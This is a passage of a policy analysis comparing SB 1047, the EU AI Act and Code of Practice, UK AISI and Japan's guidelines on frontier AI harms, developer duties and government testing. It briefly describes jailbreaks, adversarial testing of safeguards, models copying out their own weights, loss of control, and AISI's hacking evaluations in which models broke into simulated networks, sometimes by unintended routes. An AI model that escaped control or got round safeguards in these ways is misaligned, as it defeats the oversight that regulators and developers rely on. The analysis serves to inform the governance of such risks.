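| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers | None |

SB 1047 and the Code use different tests even for the same kinds of harm. SB 1047 defines each harm by its result, such as the number of casualties or the cost. The Code's test is how much a model adds to what people could already do, for instance by lowering the barriers for someone who wants a weapon. Under the Code, a model that nobody can shut down is already a loss-of-control concern, while under SB 1047 there would be a critical harm only once such a model had caused enough damage.

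A provider must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. The Code lists examples to consider, including risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, the environment, democratic processes and animal welfare. The provider then decides which are systemic for its model.

The AI Act handles most everyday harms through its rules on how AI is used. The overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. It also lists high-risk uses such as exam scoring, credit scoring and software that sorts job applications.

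The European Commission has published detailed examples for hiring. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if a recruiter can overrule it, because recruiters rely on the ranking and it could rank women or people with disabilities lower. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt, and one that helps applicants improve their CVs falls outside the high-risk category. The law can therefore treat two products differently even if both use the same model.

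### The UK's narrower focus

No statute says which harms UK AISI should study, so ministers can change its priorities with an announcement. They did so in February 2025, when they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also studies whether models could escape human control.

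The government said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). When the institute launched in 2023, ministers had described a much wider remit, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* therefore called the new focus a significant departure.

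The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, and that Kyle said its work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects society, was among the experts who objected. Hogarth and Kyle may well have been right about most of the staff's daily work. But the change went beyond the name, because ministers had publicly dropped bias from the remit and the institute gained a new team on criminal misuse.

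Other UK bodies deal with the harms the institute leaves out. The Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination in recruitment. Rejected applicants can take employers to an employment tribunal, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate. The data protection authority covers the misuse of applicants' personal data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the rules on illegal content online. Most of the law these bodies enforce targets whoever uses a model or runs a service, which is often not the company that trained the model.

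### Japan's long list and short list

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business set out ten principles. Companies should keep AI human-centered, safe, fair, secure and respectful of privacy. They should also be transparent and accountable, and support education, fair competition and innovation.

An annex to the guidelines describes the risks under more than twenty headings, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The risks include false answers, leaks of confidential data, overreliance on AI, damage to democracy and energy use. In March 2026 the ministries added risks from AI agents and robots, such as actions that no human intended. The annex also warns companies against treating the list as a reason to avoid AI, and calls on them to weigh the risks against the benefits and use AI actively. An expert group is now revising the list, and the ministries plan to publish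 the new version in late March 2027.

The Cabinet Office working group chose the much shorter list for the binding rules that the government now plans. Its November 2026 outline lists cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, nuclear or similar weapons, and serious disruption from AI that behaves unexpectedly.

The group considered it inappropriate to handle every AI risk in one law, 日本時事新聞 reported. It wants new rules only where existing law cannot deal with an unknown risk, or where harm on an unprecedented scale has become a concrete prospect. Existing laws and the guidelines would continue to cover everything else. The outline's list of harms is close to SB 1047's, but the outline requires "grave" harm and has no equivalent of the bill's $500 million figure.

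### Three cases

The hypothetical cases below show the differences more clearly. Each involves a model large enough and widely enough used for every regime to cover it. Japan's column includes the outline, which is only a proposal.

| Case | SB 1047 | EU | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a pathogen that could kill thousands | Critical harm | Systemic risk, named in the Code | UK AISI studies the risk; developers have no specific duty | Within the outline |
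| Hiring software ranks women below equally qualified men | Not covered | High-risk use, with duties from December 2027 | Equality and data protection law | Guidelines and existing law |
| A model helps attackers shut down hospitals, at a cost of $200 million and without mass casualties | Below the damage threshold | Systemic risk, named in the Code | UK AISI studies the risk; developers have no specific duty | Probably within the outline, if the harm counts as grave |

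All four governments treat the pathogen as a serious risk, and the regimes differ mainly in whether the developer must address it. They also differ on accidental releases, such as when a careless researcher using the model for legitimate work lets a dangerous virus escape. The Code explicitly covers accidents. SB 1047's first item requires a weapon, so the escape would count only as a harm of comparable severity. Japan's outline refers to terrorism.

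SB 1047 would not have covered hiring software that discriminates against women, regardless of how many it rejected, because the harm isn't one to public safety or security. The discrimination would still have been illegal in California, since the bill left duties under other laws in place. In the EU, the high-risk rules will apply to both the software's provider and the employer, but not for another year. Only one of the delayed standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that is kept up to date. Until the duties start, rejected applicants in the EU must rely mostly on older discrimination and data protection law, much as applicants in Britain do.

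In Japan, the guidelines' fairness principle applies to the hiring software, and an equal opportunity law bans sex discrimination in recruitment. Because the software harmed people's rights, the government could also investigate under the AI Promotion Act and then advise the companies involved.

SB 1047 would probably not cover the hospital attack on its own. Hospitals could count as critical infrastructure, which the bill defines partly by how losing it would affect public health in California, but $200 million is only 40% of the required damage. A court would probably not accept the attack as a harm of "comparable severity" either, since that would make the $500 million figure pointless. However, the bill counts a series of cyberattacks together, so three attacks of this size would cause $600 million of damage and pass the threshold.

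The threshold would also have mattered less before a model's release than after an attack. SB 1047's duties concerned the risk a model posed, and a developer can't build a model that can help with a $200 million attack but not a $500 million one, because the final cost depends on factors such as the quality of the hospitals' backups. A developer that took reasonable care to prevent the larger attack would have prevented many smaller ones too.

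The EU has no such cost threshold. The Code's cyber risk covers "large-scale" and "sophisticated" attacks on critical systems, though a crude attack on one small clinic would probably not qualify as either.

### Whether a short list is enough

SB 1047 left out many of the harms that AI was most likely to cause. The Assembly committee's analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who described risks ranging from deeper inequality to manipulation, misinformation and loss of control. Only loss of control clearly fits the bill's definition of harm. More recent events also support the bill's critics. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. According to its preamble, the ban was urgently needed because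 such apps had spread so widely. These apps seriously harm many people but fall far short of a mass-casualty threshold.

However, the EU's much longer list did not originally cover these apps either, so legislators had to amend it.

The main defense of a short list is that it keeps duties proportionate. The committee's staff argued that SB 1047 would prohibit the use of models only in extreme cases, and the EU's experience gives this argument some support. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the AI Act's compliance burden turned out heavier than expected. Raposo (2026) goes further in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement merely bought time.

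This evidence supports SB 1047's list less strongly than it appears to. According to the preamble, the burden comes from delays in standards and national authorities, and Raposo's complaint is about the rules on uses, which apply to a great many companies. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to manage systemic risks under the model rules. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can consider a few more kinds of harm at modest expense, but the same work could put a small firm that sells recruitment software out of business.

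A better reason to keep a harm off the developer's list is that someone else can more easily prevent it. An employer and its software supplier know which applicants they rejected and can check the results for bias. The company that trained the underlying model usually can't, so SB 1047 was right to leave hiring to other laws. This reason doesn't apply to the hospital attack, because the attackers will ignore any rule and the hospital can't control what the model will do.

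By this standard, the worst omission from SB 1047 is large-scale manipulation. If a model is unusually good at changing people's minds, its developer can find out before anyone else, and a rule aimed at one use or one website would cover only part of the problem. Japan's outline doesn't name manipulation either. But California's legislators would have had trouble adding it. Investigators can count casualties and estimate damage, but they have no agreed way to measure how far a model has distorted an election, and a state law on persuasion would soon have faced a First Amendment challenge.

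## Duties before training and release

SB 1047 would have required a developer to finish most of its preparations before training began. The EU AI Act's duties apply throughout a model's life. UK law sets no such duties, and Japan's guidelines recommend many of the same precautions but are voluntary.

To compare the duties, suppose a company plans to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It will start training in March and release the model in September. SB 1047 would have covered this model, and the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk.

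### SB 1047 before training

Section 22603(a) of SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, lists the company's first duties. By March, the company would have needed reasonable cybersecurity protections for the model and every version of it that the company controlled. The protections would have had to suit the risk, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. Hacking groups that work for governments are the usual example. A model's weights become worth stealing long before training ends, and the company can't take back a stolen copy.

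The company also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and all derivatives under the company's control, such as copies, fine-tuned versions and versions combined with other software. The company had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. For instance, if a power company had built the model into its control room, switching it off without warning could cause a blackout.

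SB 1047 required developers to set their own conditions for shutting a model down, in their safety and security protocols. Even so, the shutdown duty was among the bill's most controversial provisions. According to CSIS, it went well beyond anything negotiators considered for the AI Act, and none of the newer frontier AI bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contain it.

The protocol was the bill's central requirement. This written plan had to cover the risks of developing and operating the model throughout its life. Its main contents were:

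- protections and procedures that would satisfy the company's duty of reasonable care if staff carried them out successfully
- requirements objective and detailed enough for the company or an outsider to check easily whether staff had followed them
- a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- an explanation of how the tests dealt with later modifications to the model
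- the conditions for a full shutdown
- the procedure for changing the protocol.

Later modifications can make a harmless model dangerous. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may explain it after someone fine-tunes the refusals away, and a model that only writes text can do much more once a user connects it to tools that run code. A company that tested only the version it planned to sell would miss both problems. The protocol also had to address whether someone could use the model to create another covered model that might cause critical harm.

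The company then had to follow its protocol as written and make senior staff responsible for compliance. It had to review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy and keep the full version until five years after it stopped offering the model. The duties before training had no exemption for research.

### SB 1047 before use or release

Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and "reasonable evaluation", a company covered by SB 1047 would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Where reasonably possible, it would also have had to record its tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests. A note that the model had "passed a biosecurity evaluation" would not have been enough, because outsiders would need the questions, settings and scoring.

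The company also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure people could trace the model's actions back to that model. Tracing is most useful for AI agents. If agents built on many companies' models are active online and one breaks into a hospital's network, investigators can't easily tell whose model it was built on.

Finally, the bill banned the company from releasing the model, or using it beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban depended on the risk that remained after safeguards, so a company could legally release a model that its assessment had found capable of helping with a weapon, provided that the safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level.

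The ban and the duties just before it did not apply to training, reasonable evaluation, or anything a company did only to comply with the law. Without this exemption, a company could not have run the tests that the assessment required. The exemption also allowed a company that discovered a dangerous capability to continue training and studying the model, as long as it maintained its cybersecurity and followed its protocol.

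SB 1047 did not exempt ordinary work inside the company, such as writing product code with the new model. Using the model to help build its successor would probably have triggered the duties too, because the exemption covered only training and evaluating the covered model itself.

SB 1047 did not require state approval before a model's release. The company had to send its first statement of compliance to the Attorney General within 30 days after the release.

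### How a court would judge reasonable care

Section 22606(b) of the bill lists four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol
- how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol
- whether its protocol was inferior, comparable or superior, in quality and implementation, to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

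Under the bill, these considerations are "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could have found a company careless even if its protocol was as good as its competitors'. American courts have long treated industry custom this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices. If no AI company tested whether its models could copy themselves to other computers, that would have helped a developer's defense under SB 1047 but would not have settled the case.

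Judging developers by how well they followed their own protocols could have discouraged them from promising much. A company that promised weekly tests but ran them monthly would have looked worse by that measure than one that promised monthly tests and ran them. But a protocol that promised little would also have counted against a company, both on its own and in comparison with competitors' protocols. The bill did not rank the four considerations, so a judge would have had to balance them.

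### Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act

In the EU, the company has two sets of duties. The first, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The company must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must explain the model's capabilities and limits to businesses that want to build on it. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. SB 1047 had no equivalent of the last two duties, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

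Article 55 sets the safety duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the copy of the article on RGPD, a compliance-training site, titled *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a provider must evaluate its model with standardized, state-of-the-art methods. These include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

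Article 55 is much shorter than SB 1047's list of duties. It doesn't mention a shutdown capability or a written protocol, and it doesn't explicitly ban releasing a model that remains too dangerous. It does refer to risks from development, though lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act's research exemption limits duties before release. The article requires providers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify by how much.

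### The Code of Practice, step by step

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* turns Article 55 into ten detailed commitments for companies that sign the Code of Practice. The company in the example starts by writing a safety and security framework, the Code's equivalent of SB 1047's protocol. The framework describes how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, who is responsible for doing so and which risks it would consider unacceptable. It must also include a forecast of when the company will have a model more dangerous than any of its existing ones. SB 1047 did not require such a forecast.

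Next, the company identifies the model's risks. It has to include the four that the Code names, look for others, and write scenarios of how each could happen.

The company then analyzes each risk by testing the model and collecting evidence from sources such as research papers, past incidents and expert interviews. One possible test is a human uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. The company uses these findings to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a range of numbers or a rating such as "moderate".

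The most important step is deciding whether the risks are acceptable. For each named risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. For biological weapons, a company might set one tier at helping a novice follow published laboratory instructions and a higher one at helping an expert design a new pathogen. The company must also justify how it uses the tiers and add a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users find a way around the safeguards.

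The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the process. In one respect, this rule is broader than SB 1047's ban, which exempted training. It also covers development, so a company that finds an unacceptable risk halfway through training must deal with it before continuing.

Safeguards under the Code must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). A company can remove dangerous material from the training data, monitor users' requests and the model's answers, train the model to refuse some requests, or give access to vetted users first.

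Under the Code, a company's cybersecurity plans must at least cover certain attackers, including disgruntled employees, AI models that try to copy out their own weights, and an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. SB 1047's reference to advanced persistent threats suggested stronger attackers than the €1 million group, but the bill gave no such figures. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable open-weight model is already available, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

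Finally, the company sends the AI Office a model report. In it, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It must also include the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the model's answers for themselves.

### When each step falls due

The table below gives the deadlines for the example company, assuming SB 1047 had become law. The company learns on 5 January 2027 that its planned model will pass the EU threshold, starts training on 1 March and releases the model on 1 September.

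| Date | SB 1047 | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2027 | No deadline | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 16 February | No deadline | Last day to approve the framework, if the company notified on 19 January |
| 23 February | No deadline | Last day to give the AI Office access to the framework, if the company approved it on 16 February |
| 1 March, training starts | Cybersecurity, shutdown capability and protocol in place | Lighter tests continue at set points throughout the model's life |
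| Before 1 September | Assessment, test records and safeguards complete, or earlier if staff use the model for other work | Full risk assessment complete |
| 1 September, release | Legal only without an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Model report due |
| 22 September | No deadline | Last day for the full model report if the company qualifies for a delay |
| 1 October | First statement of compliance due | No deadline |
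| 1 March 2028 | Yearly review of the protocol due | Updated model report due, if the model is still among the company's most capable and has changed |

In this example, the company needs its EU framework before training starts, much as it would have needed SB 1047's protocol. The EU deadline falls that early only because the company knew early how large the model would be. If it instead decided in June to extend a smaller training run past the threshold, the EU deadlines for notification and the framework would fall in the summer.

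A company can send the AI Office its model report as late as the day of release. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. In either case, the public may already have the model before officials can read the report and act on it. Like SB 1047, the Code is not a licensing system.

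### Who has signed the Code and what it changes

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 just before the duties began to apply, so some early signatories are no longer on the list. The total is also a poor measure of how many companies follow the safety process, because the Commission made the safety chapter optional for providers with no plans for a model with systemic risk.

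xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The list doesn't include DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other major Chinese developer, although their absence alone doesn't show that they refused.

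Signing changes only how a company can show that it meets its duties under the Act. OpenAI can point to its compliance with the Code, while Meta has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. According to the European Commission, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission also has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

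A company that doesn't sign the Code can design a better or cheaper process of its own. But the Commission has accepted the Code as adequate, so its staff will probably compare any alternative with it. Meta may therefore have to do much of the same work, with less certainty that it is enough. Under Article 53, providers can rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonized technical standard. Complying with that standard would give them a presumption of conformity, which the Code doesn't provide.

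### No equivalent duty in the UK

No UK statute requires the example company to write a safety plan, test its model for dangerous capabilities or be able to shut it down. It could train the model in London and release it without telling the government. Many leading developers publish safety frameworks, as they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and some let UK AISI test their models. A company could stop doing either without breaking the law, although it would be breaking a promise.

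People harmed by a model could sue its developer under ordinary UK negligence law, but only after the harm had happened, and they would have to prove what caused it. SB 1047 would have required the developer to take precautions and document them before any harm occurred.

### Japan's guidelines and the duty to cooperate

The current version of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026. 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), the responsible ministries' overview, sorts the recommendations for developers by stage. While preparing data and training a model, a developer should handle personal data and copyrighted material lawfully, control access to the data and check it for bias. During development, it should make the model robust enough to handle unexpected conditions, look for ways to minimize risks, build in security and keep records that can be checked later. After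 development, it should watch for new kinds of attack and inform others about the model's foreseeable risks and how to reduce them.

Several of these recommendations resemble SB 1047's duties. The main text of the AI Guidelines for Business recommends that developers document how they built a system so that third parties can verify it as far as possible, much as the bill required records that would let outsiders replicate a developer's tests. It also recommends that companies keep AI under human control where its nature and use call for this, and that they prepare for a loss of safety. But these recommendations are voluntary and limited to what a company's resources allow, and the main text has no equivalent of the bill's ban on releasing models that are too dangerous.

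The guidelines refer developers of the most advanced systems to the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process. Earlier versions said these developers should comply with the code, but version 1.2 says only that it is desirable for them to refer to it. The ministries softened this wording about eight months before a government working group discussed penalties for providers of the most powerful models.

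The next version may be more specific about shutdown. 日本時事新聞 reported in November 2026 that the ministries' drafts include limiting AI agents' permissions and stopping agents that behave abnormally, with separate advice for developers, providers and users.

According to the guidelines, Japan chose this approach because legislation lags behind the technology and detailed rules could hold back innovation in a country that hopes AI will make up for its shrinking workforce. The guidelines also warn companies that they could lose business if the public finds their precautions inadequate. This gives a company that sells to cautious Japanese customers a real incentive to take precautions, but the incentive is much weaker for risks that customers can't see, such as a model's ability to help with a weapon.

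Only one of the AI Promotion Act's 28 articles, Article 7, effectively addresses businesses, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026). Under that article, companies are to "endeavor" to use AI actively and "must" cooperate with government measures. The duty to cooperate is clearly stronger, but neither provision carries a penalty. The firm cites press reports that the government has considered publishing companies' names in some cases.

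In December 2025, the government also issued a non-binding guideline under the Act. Among other things, it asks companies to involve senior management in overseeing AI, plan for outages, and assess the risk that criminals will misuse their systems. The example company's duty to cooperate could mean answering officials' questions about its model, but the company would not have to complete a risk assessment before release.

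### Do developers write their own standards?

Under both SB 1047 and the Code, the developer writes the safety plan it must then follow. Critics can reasonably object that this lets companies regulate themselves. A company that fears losing its lead to a competitor has a reason to set its highest acceptable risk tier just above whatever its new model can do. The history of American state bills also supports the objection, since CSIS found that the bills mirroring existing industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed.

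SB 1047 guarded fairly well against companies writing weak protocols for themselves. The protocol had to be strong enough to satisfy the duty of reasonable care, a standard the company did not write. A protocol that promised to test the model "as appropriate" would fail the requirement for objective, checkable rules. One that allowed any release unless the model could design a pathogen without human help would be easy for outsiders to check, but it would probably be too lax to meet the duty of reasonable care, so a company could follow it exactly and still break the law.

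The company also had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency had to issue its own guidance every year, including more detail on the developers' duties.

The Code leaves more to the company, which defines the tiers and decides whether a risk is acceptable. But the company must justify those choices to the AI Office, and its methods must generally be at least state of the art. The value of these requirements depends on whether the AI Office has staff who can recognize a badly chosen tier. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter were worried about this and, in a statement published with the European Commission's final text, called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They cited UK AISI as an example of how a government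 can recruit leading technical experts.

Writing the tests into law would avoid the problem but probably give a worse result, because a test list from 2024 would have missed much of what AI agents can do at the end of 2026. Developers know their own models best, so it makes sense for them to draft the plan as long as somebody else can reject it. SB 1047 had the firmer outside standard for rejecting a plan, but the EU has the better procedure, because signatories must send the AI Office their full frameworks and reports. California's Attorney General would have had to ask for an unredacted protocol.

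### Is reasonable care too vague to follow?

In August, the example company must decide whether the remaining risk is "unreasonable", and SB 1047 gives no number for deciding this. Judge Hand, who wrote the tugboat opinion, later described a person as careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose an extra safeguard would cost $2 million and prevent an attack causing $500 million of damage. If the probability of the attack is 1%, the expected loss is $5 million and the company should add the safeguard. If the probability is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $500,000 and the company needn't add it. The safeguard is worth its cost only if the probability is above 0.4%, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack precisely enough to know whether it is.

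However, the uncertainty matters less as the possible loss grows. For an attack that would cause $50 billion of damage, the expected loss is $50 million at a probability of 0.1% and $500 million at 1%. The $2 million safeguard is worthwhile in both cases. The formula becomes unhelpful again when the precaution is very expensive, such as delaying the release by six months. A company and a regulator are also most likely to disagree over these decisions.

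SB 1047's standard of care is hardly new. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so a careless AI developer could be sued without the bill. Doctors and engineers work under similar standards, but they can rely on decades of court decisions and professional rules, and AI developers have almost none. The state's first guidance was not due until 1 January 2027, about two years after the bill would normally have taken effect.

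Many of the bill's duties did not depend on the standard. A company knows whether it can shut down its model, has a protocol and has kept its test records. The standard's vagueness mainly affected the choice of safeguards and the decision to release, and the EU has not solved that problem either. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, but does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

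Providers in the EU can discuss difficult cases with the staff of the AI Office, which also chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to keep the application of the Code consistent. SB 1047's final text did not require any official to tell a developer in advance whether its safeguards were sufficient. For a company that had just spent more than $100 million on training, this was a more serious flaw than the wording of the standard.

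## Testing by government safety institutes

Under SB 1047 and the EU's Code of Practice, developers test their own models and write up the results. To check those results, a government needs its own testers with access to the model. The UK has built a respected testing team without passing a law. SB 1047 would have imposed legal duties on developers, but its final text created no state body to test their models.

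### How UK AISI gets hold of a model

UK AISI gets models before release because developers agree to provide them. Some of these agreements are written. On its website, the institute announces a new research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind. Such memorandums normally record what both sides intend to do, and courts don't usually enforce them.

The institute sometimes works with versions of a model that the public never gets. For hacking tests it published in December 2026, it used OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. A model that refuses to attack a network scores zero on a hacking test, whatever someone could do with stolen weights or a good jailbreak. Testing without safeguards shows what such a person could do, though it overstates what an ordinary customer can get the model to do. The institute also tests safeguards by trying to break them.

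Developers can use the findings to fix problems before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. But the developer decides how to respond to a finding, and can retrain the model, add a filter, delay the release or do nothing.

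The institute also briefs ministers and works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, which turns findings into advice for businesses. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Everyone else depends on what the institute chooses to publish, which may come out after the model is released.

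In October 2026, Narayan put the institute's staff at over a hundred technical experts. Its funding is £80 million a year, according to a speech on 5 December by Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she contrasted this with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year, 25,000 times as much. The contrast is a little unfair, since most of that money has nothing to do with the models the institute tests. The institute costs roughly as much per year as the computing power for the smallest training run SB 1047 would have covered, which is a closer comparison.

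The institute may get more money from the government's latest Budget, which put £500 million towards testing frontier AI, cyber defenses that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this will go to the institute.

### How fast models are learning to hack

UK AISI published its best-known recent finding in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026. To compare hacking ability across models and over time, the institute's staff measured tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them.

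In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target, which might involve attacking a website or taking a program apart to learn how it works. The staff timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They ran each model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and estimated the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes.

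In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. The difference is large over a year:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

So the time horizon was growing almost sixfold a year, and not threefold as the institute had thought a few months earlier.

Two newer models then beat even the faster trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate, so the trend predicted an eight-hour model around August 2027. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks, each estimated at over eight hours, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once staff removed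 the token limit.

The doubling time is more robust than the small number of models behind it may suggest. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model from before Mythos Preview is left out, and the institute calculated a similar 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software tasks. The time horizons of the newest models are much less certain. There are only six tasks, and the longest takes a human 12 hours, so they can't show the upper limit of a model that completes them all. The token limit also lowers scores, but the institute keeps it because without it the models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon.

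### Attacks on simulated networks

Short, self-contained tasks leave out much of what an attacker has to do, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network, and a full attack takes 32 steps. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, and nobody defends the network.

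In the tests reported in May 2026, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The Mythos Preview result came from a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which did better than the version the institute had tested before release. A single test before launch can therefore miss a jump in ability, which is a good reason for the EU Code's requirement to keep testing throughout a model's life.

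By the end of the year, the institute had built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run that finished. They found routes that the builders hadn't intended. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute ran these tests with safeguards off.

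The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) draws a practical conclusion for all organizations. The institute is most useful in cases like this, where its staff can measure a danger that a company might prefer to describe vaguely and another part of government can warn people about it.

The institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but only after their release, when everyone else can download them too. It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

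### What the institute cannot do

UK AISI has no right to access a model, and it cannot block a release or require a developer to disclose an incident. If its staff think a model is too dangerous to release and the company disagrees, the company can release it anyway.

The institute's access to models has been inconsistent since its first year. In 2024, a different House of Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at a summit in November 2023. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that the committee called on the next government to identify any developer that had refused.

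A more serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure the systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

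Access resumed after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. The next round of testing began quickly, but the British government had learned that a request from a foreign government could interrupt its main source of evidence. Problems with access may also have begun before the request became public. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

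### The ten gaps

Five weeks after access returned, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*. The committee praises the institute's work and wants to protect it, but concludes that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access, disclosure or action. SB 1047 had something on nearly all of the ten gaps that it lists:

| Gap in the UK's framework | Closest provision in SB 1047 |
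|---|---|
| 1. No definition of harms and acceptable risk | "Critical harm" and the duty of reasonable care |
| 2. No statutory access to models | Attorney General could see the unredacted protocol, but had no right to test the model |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Yearly outside audits |
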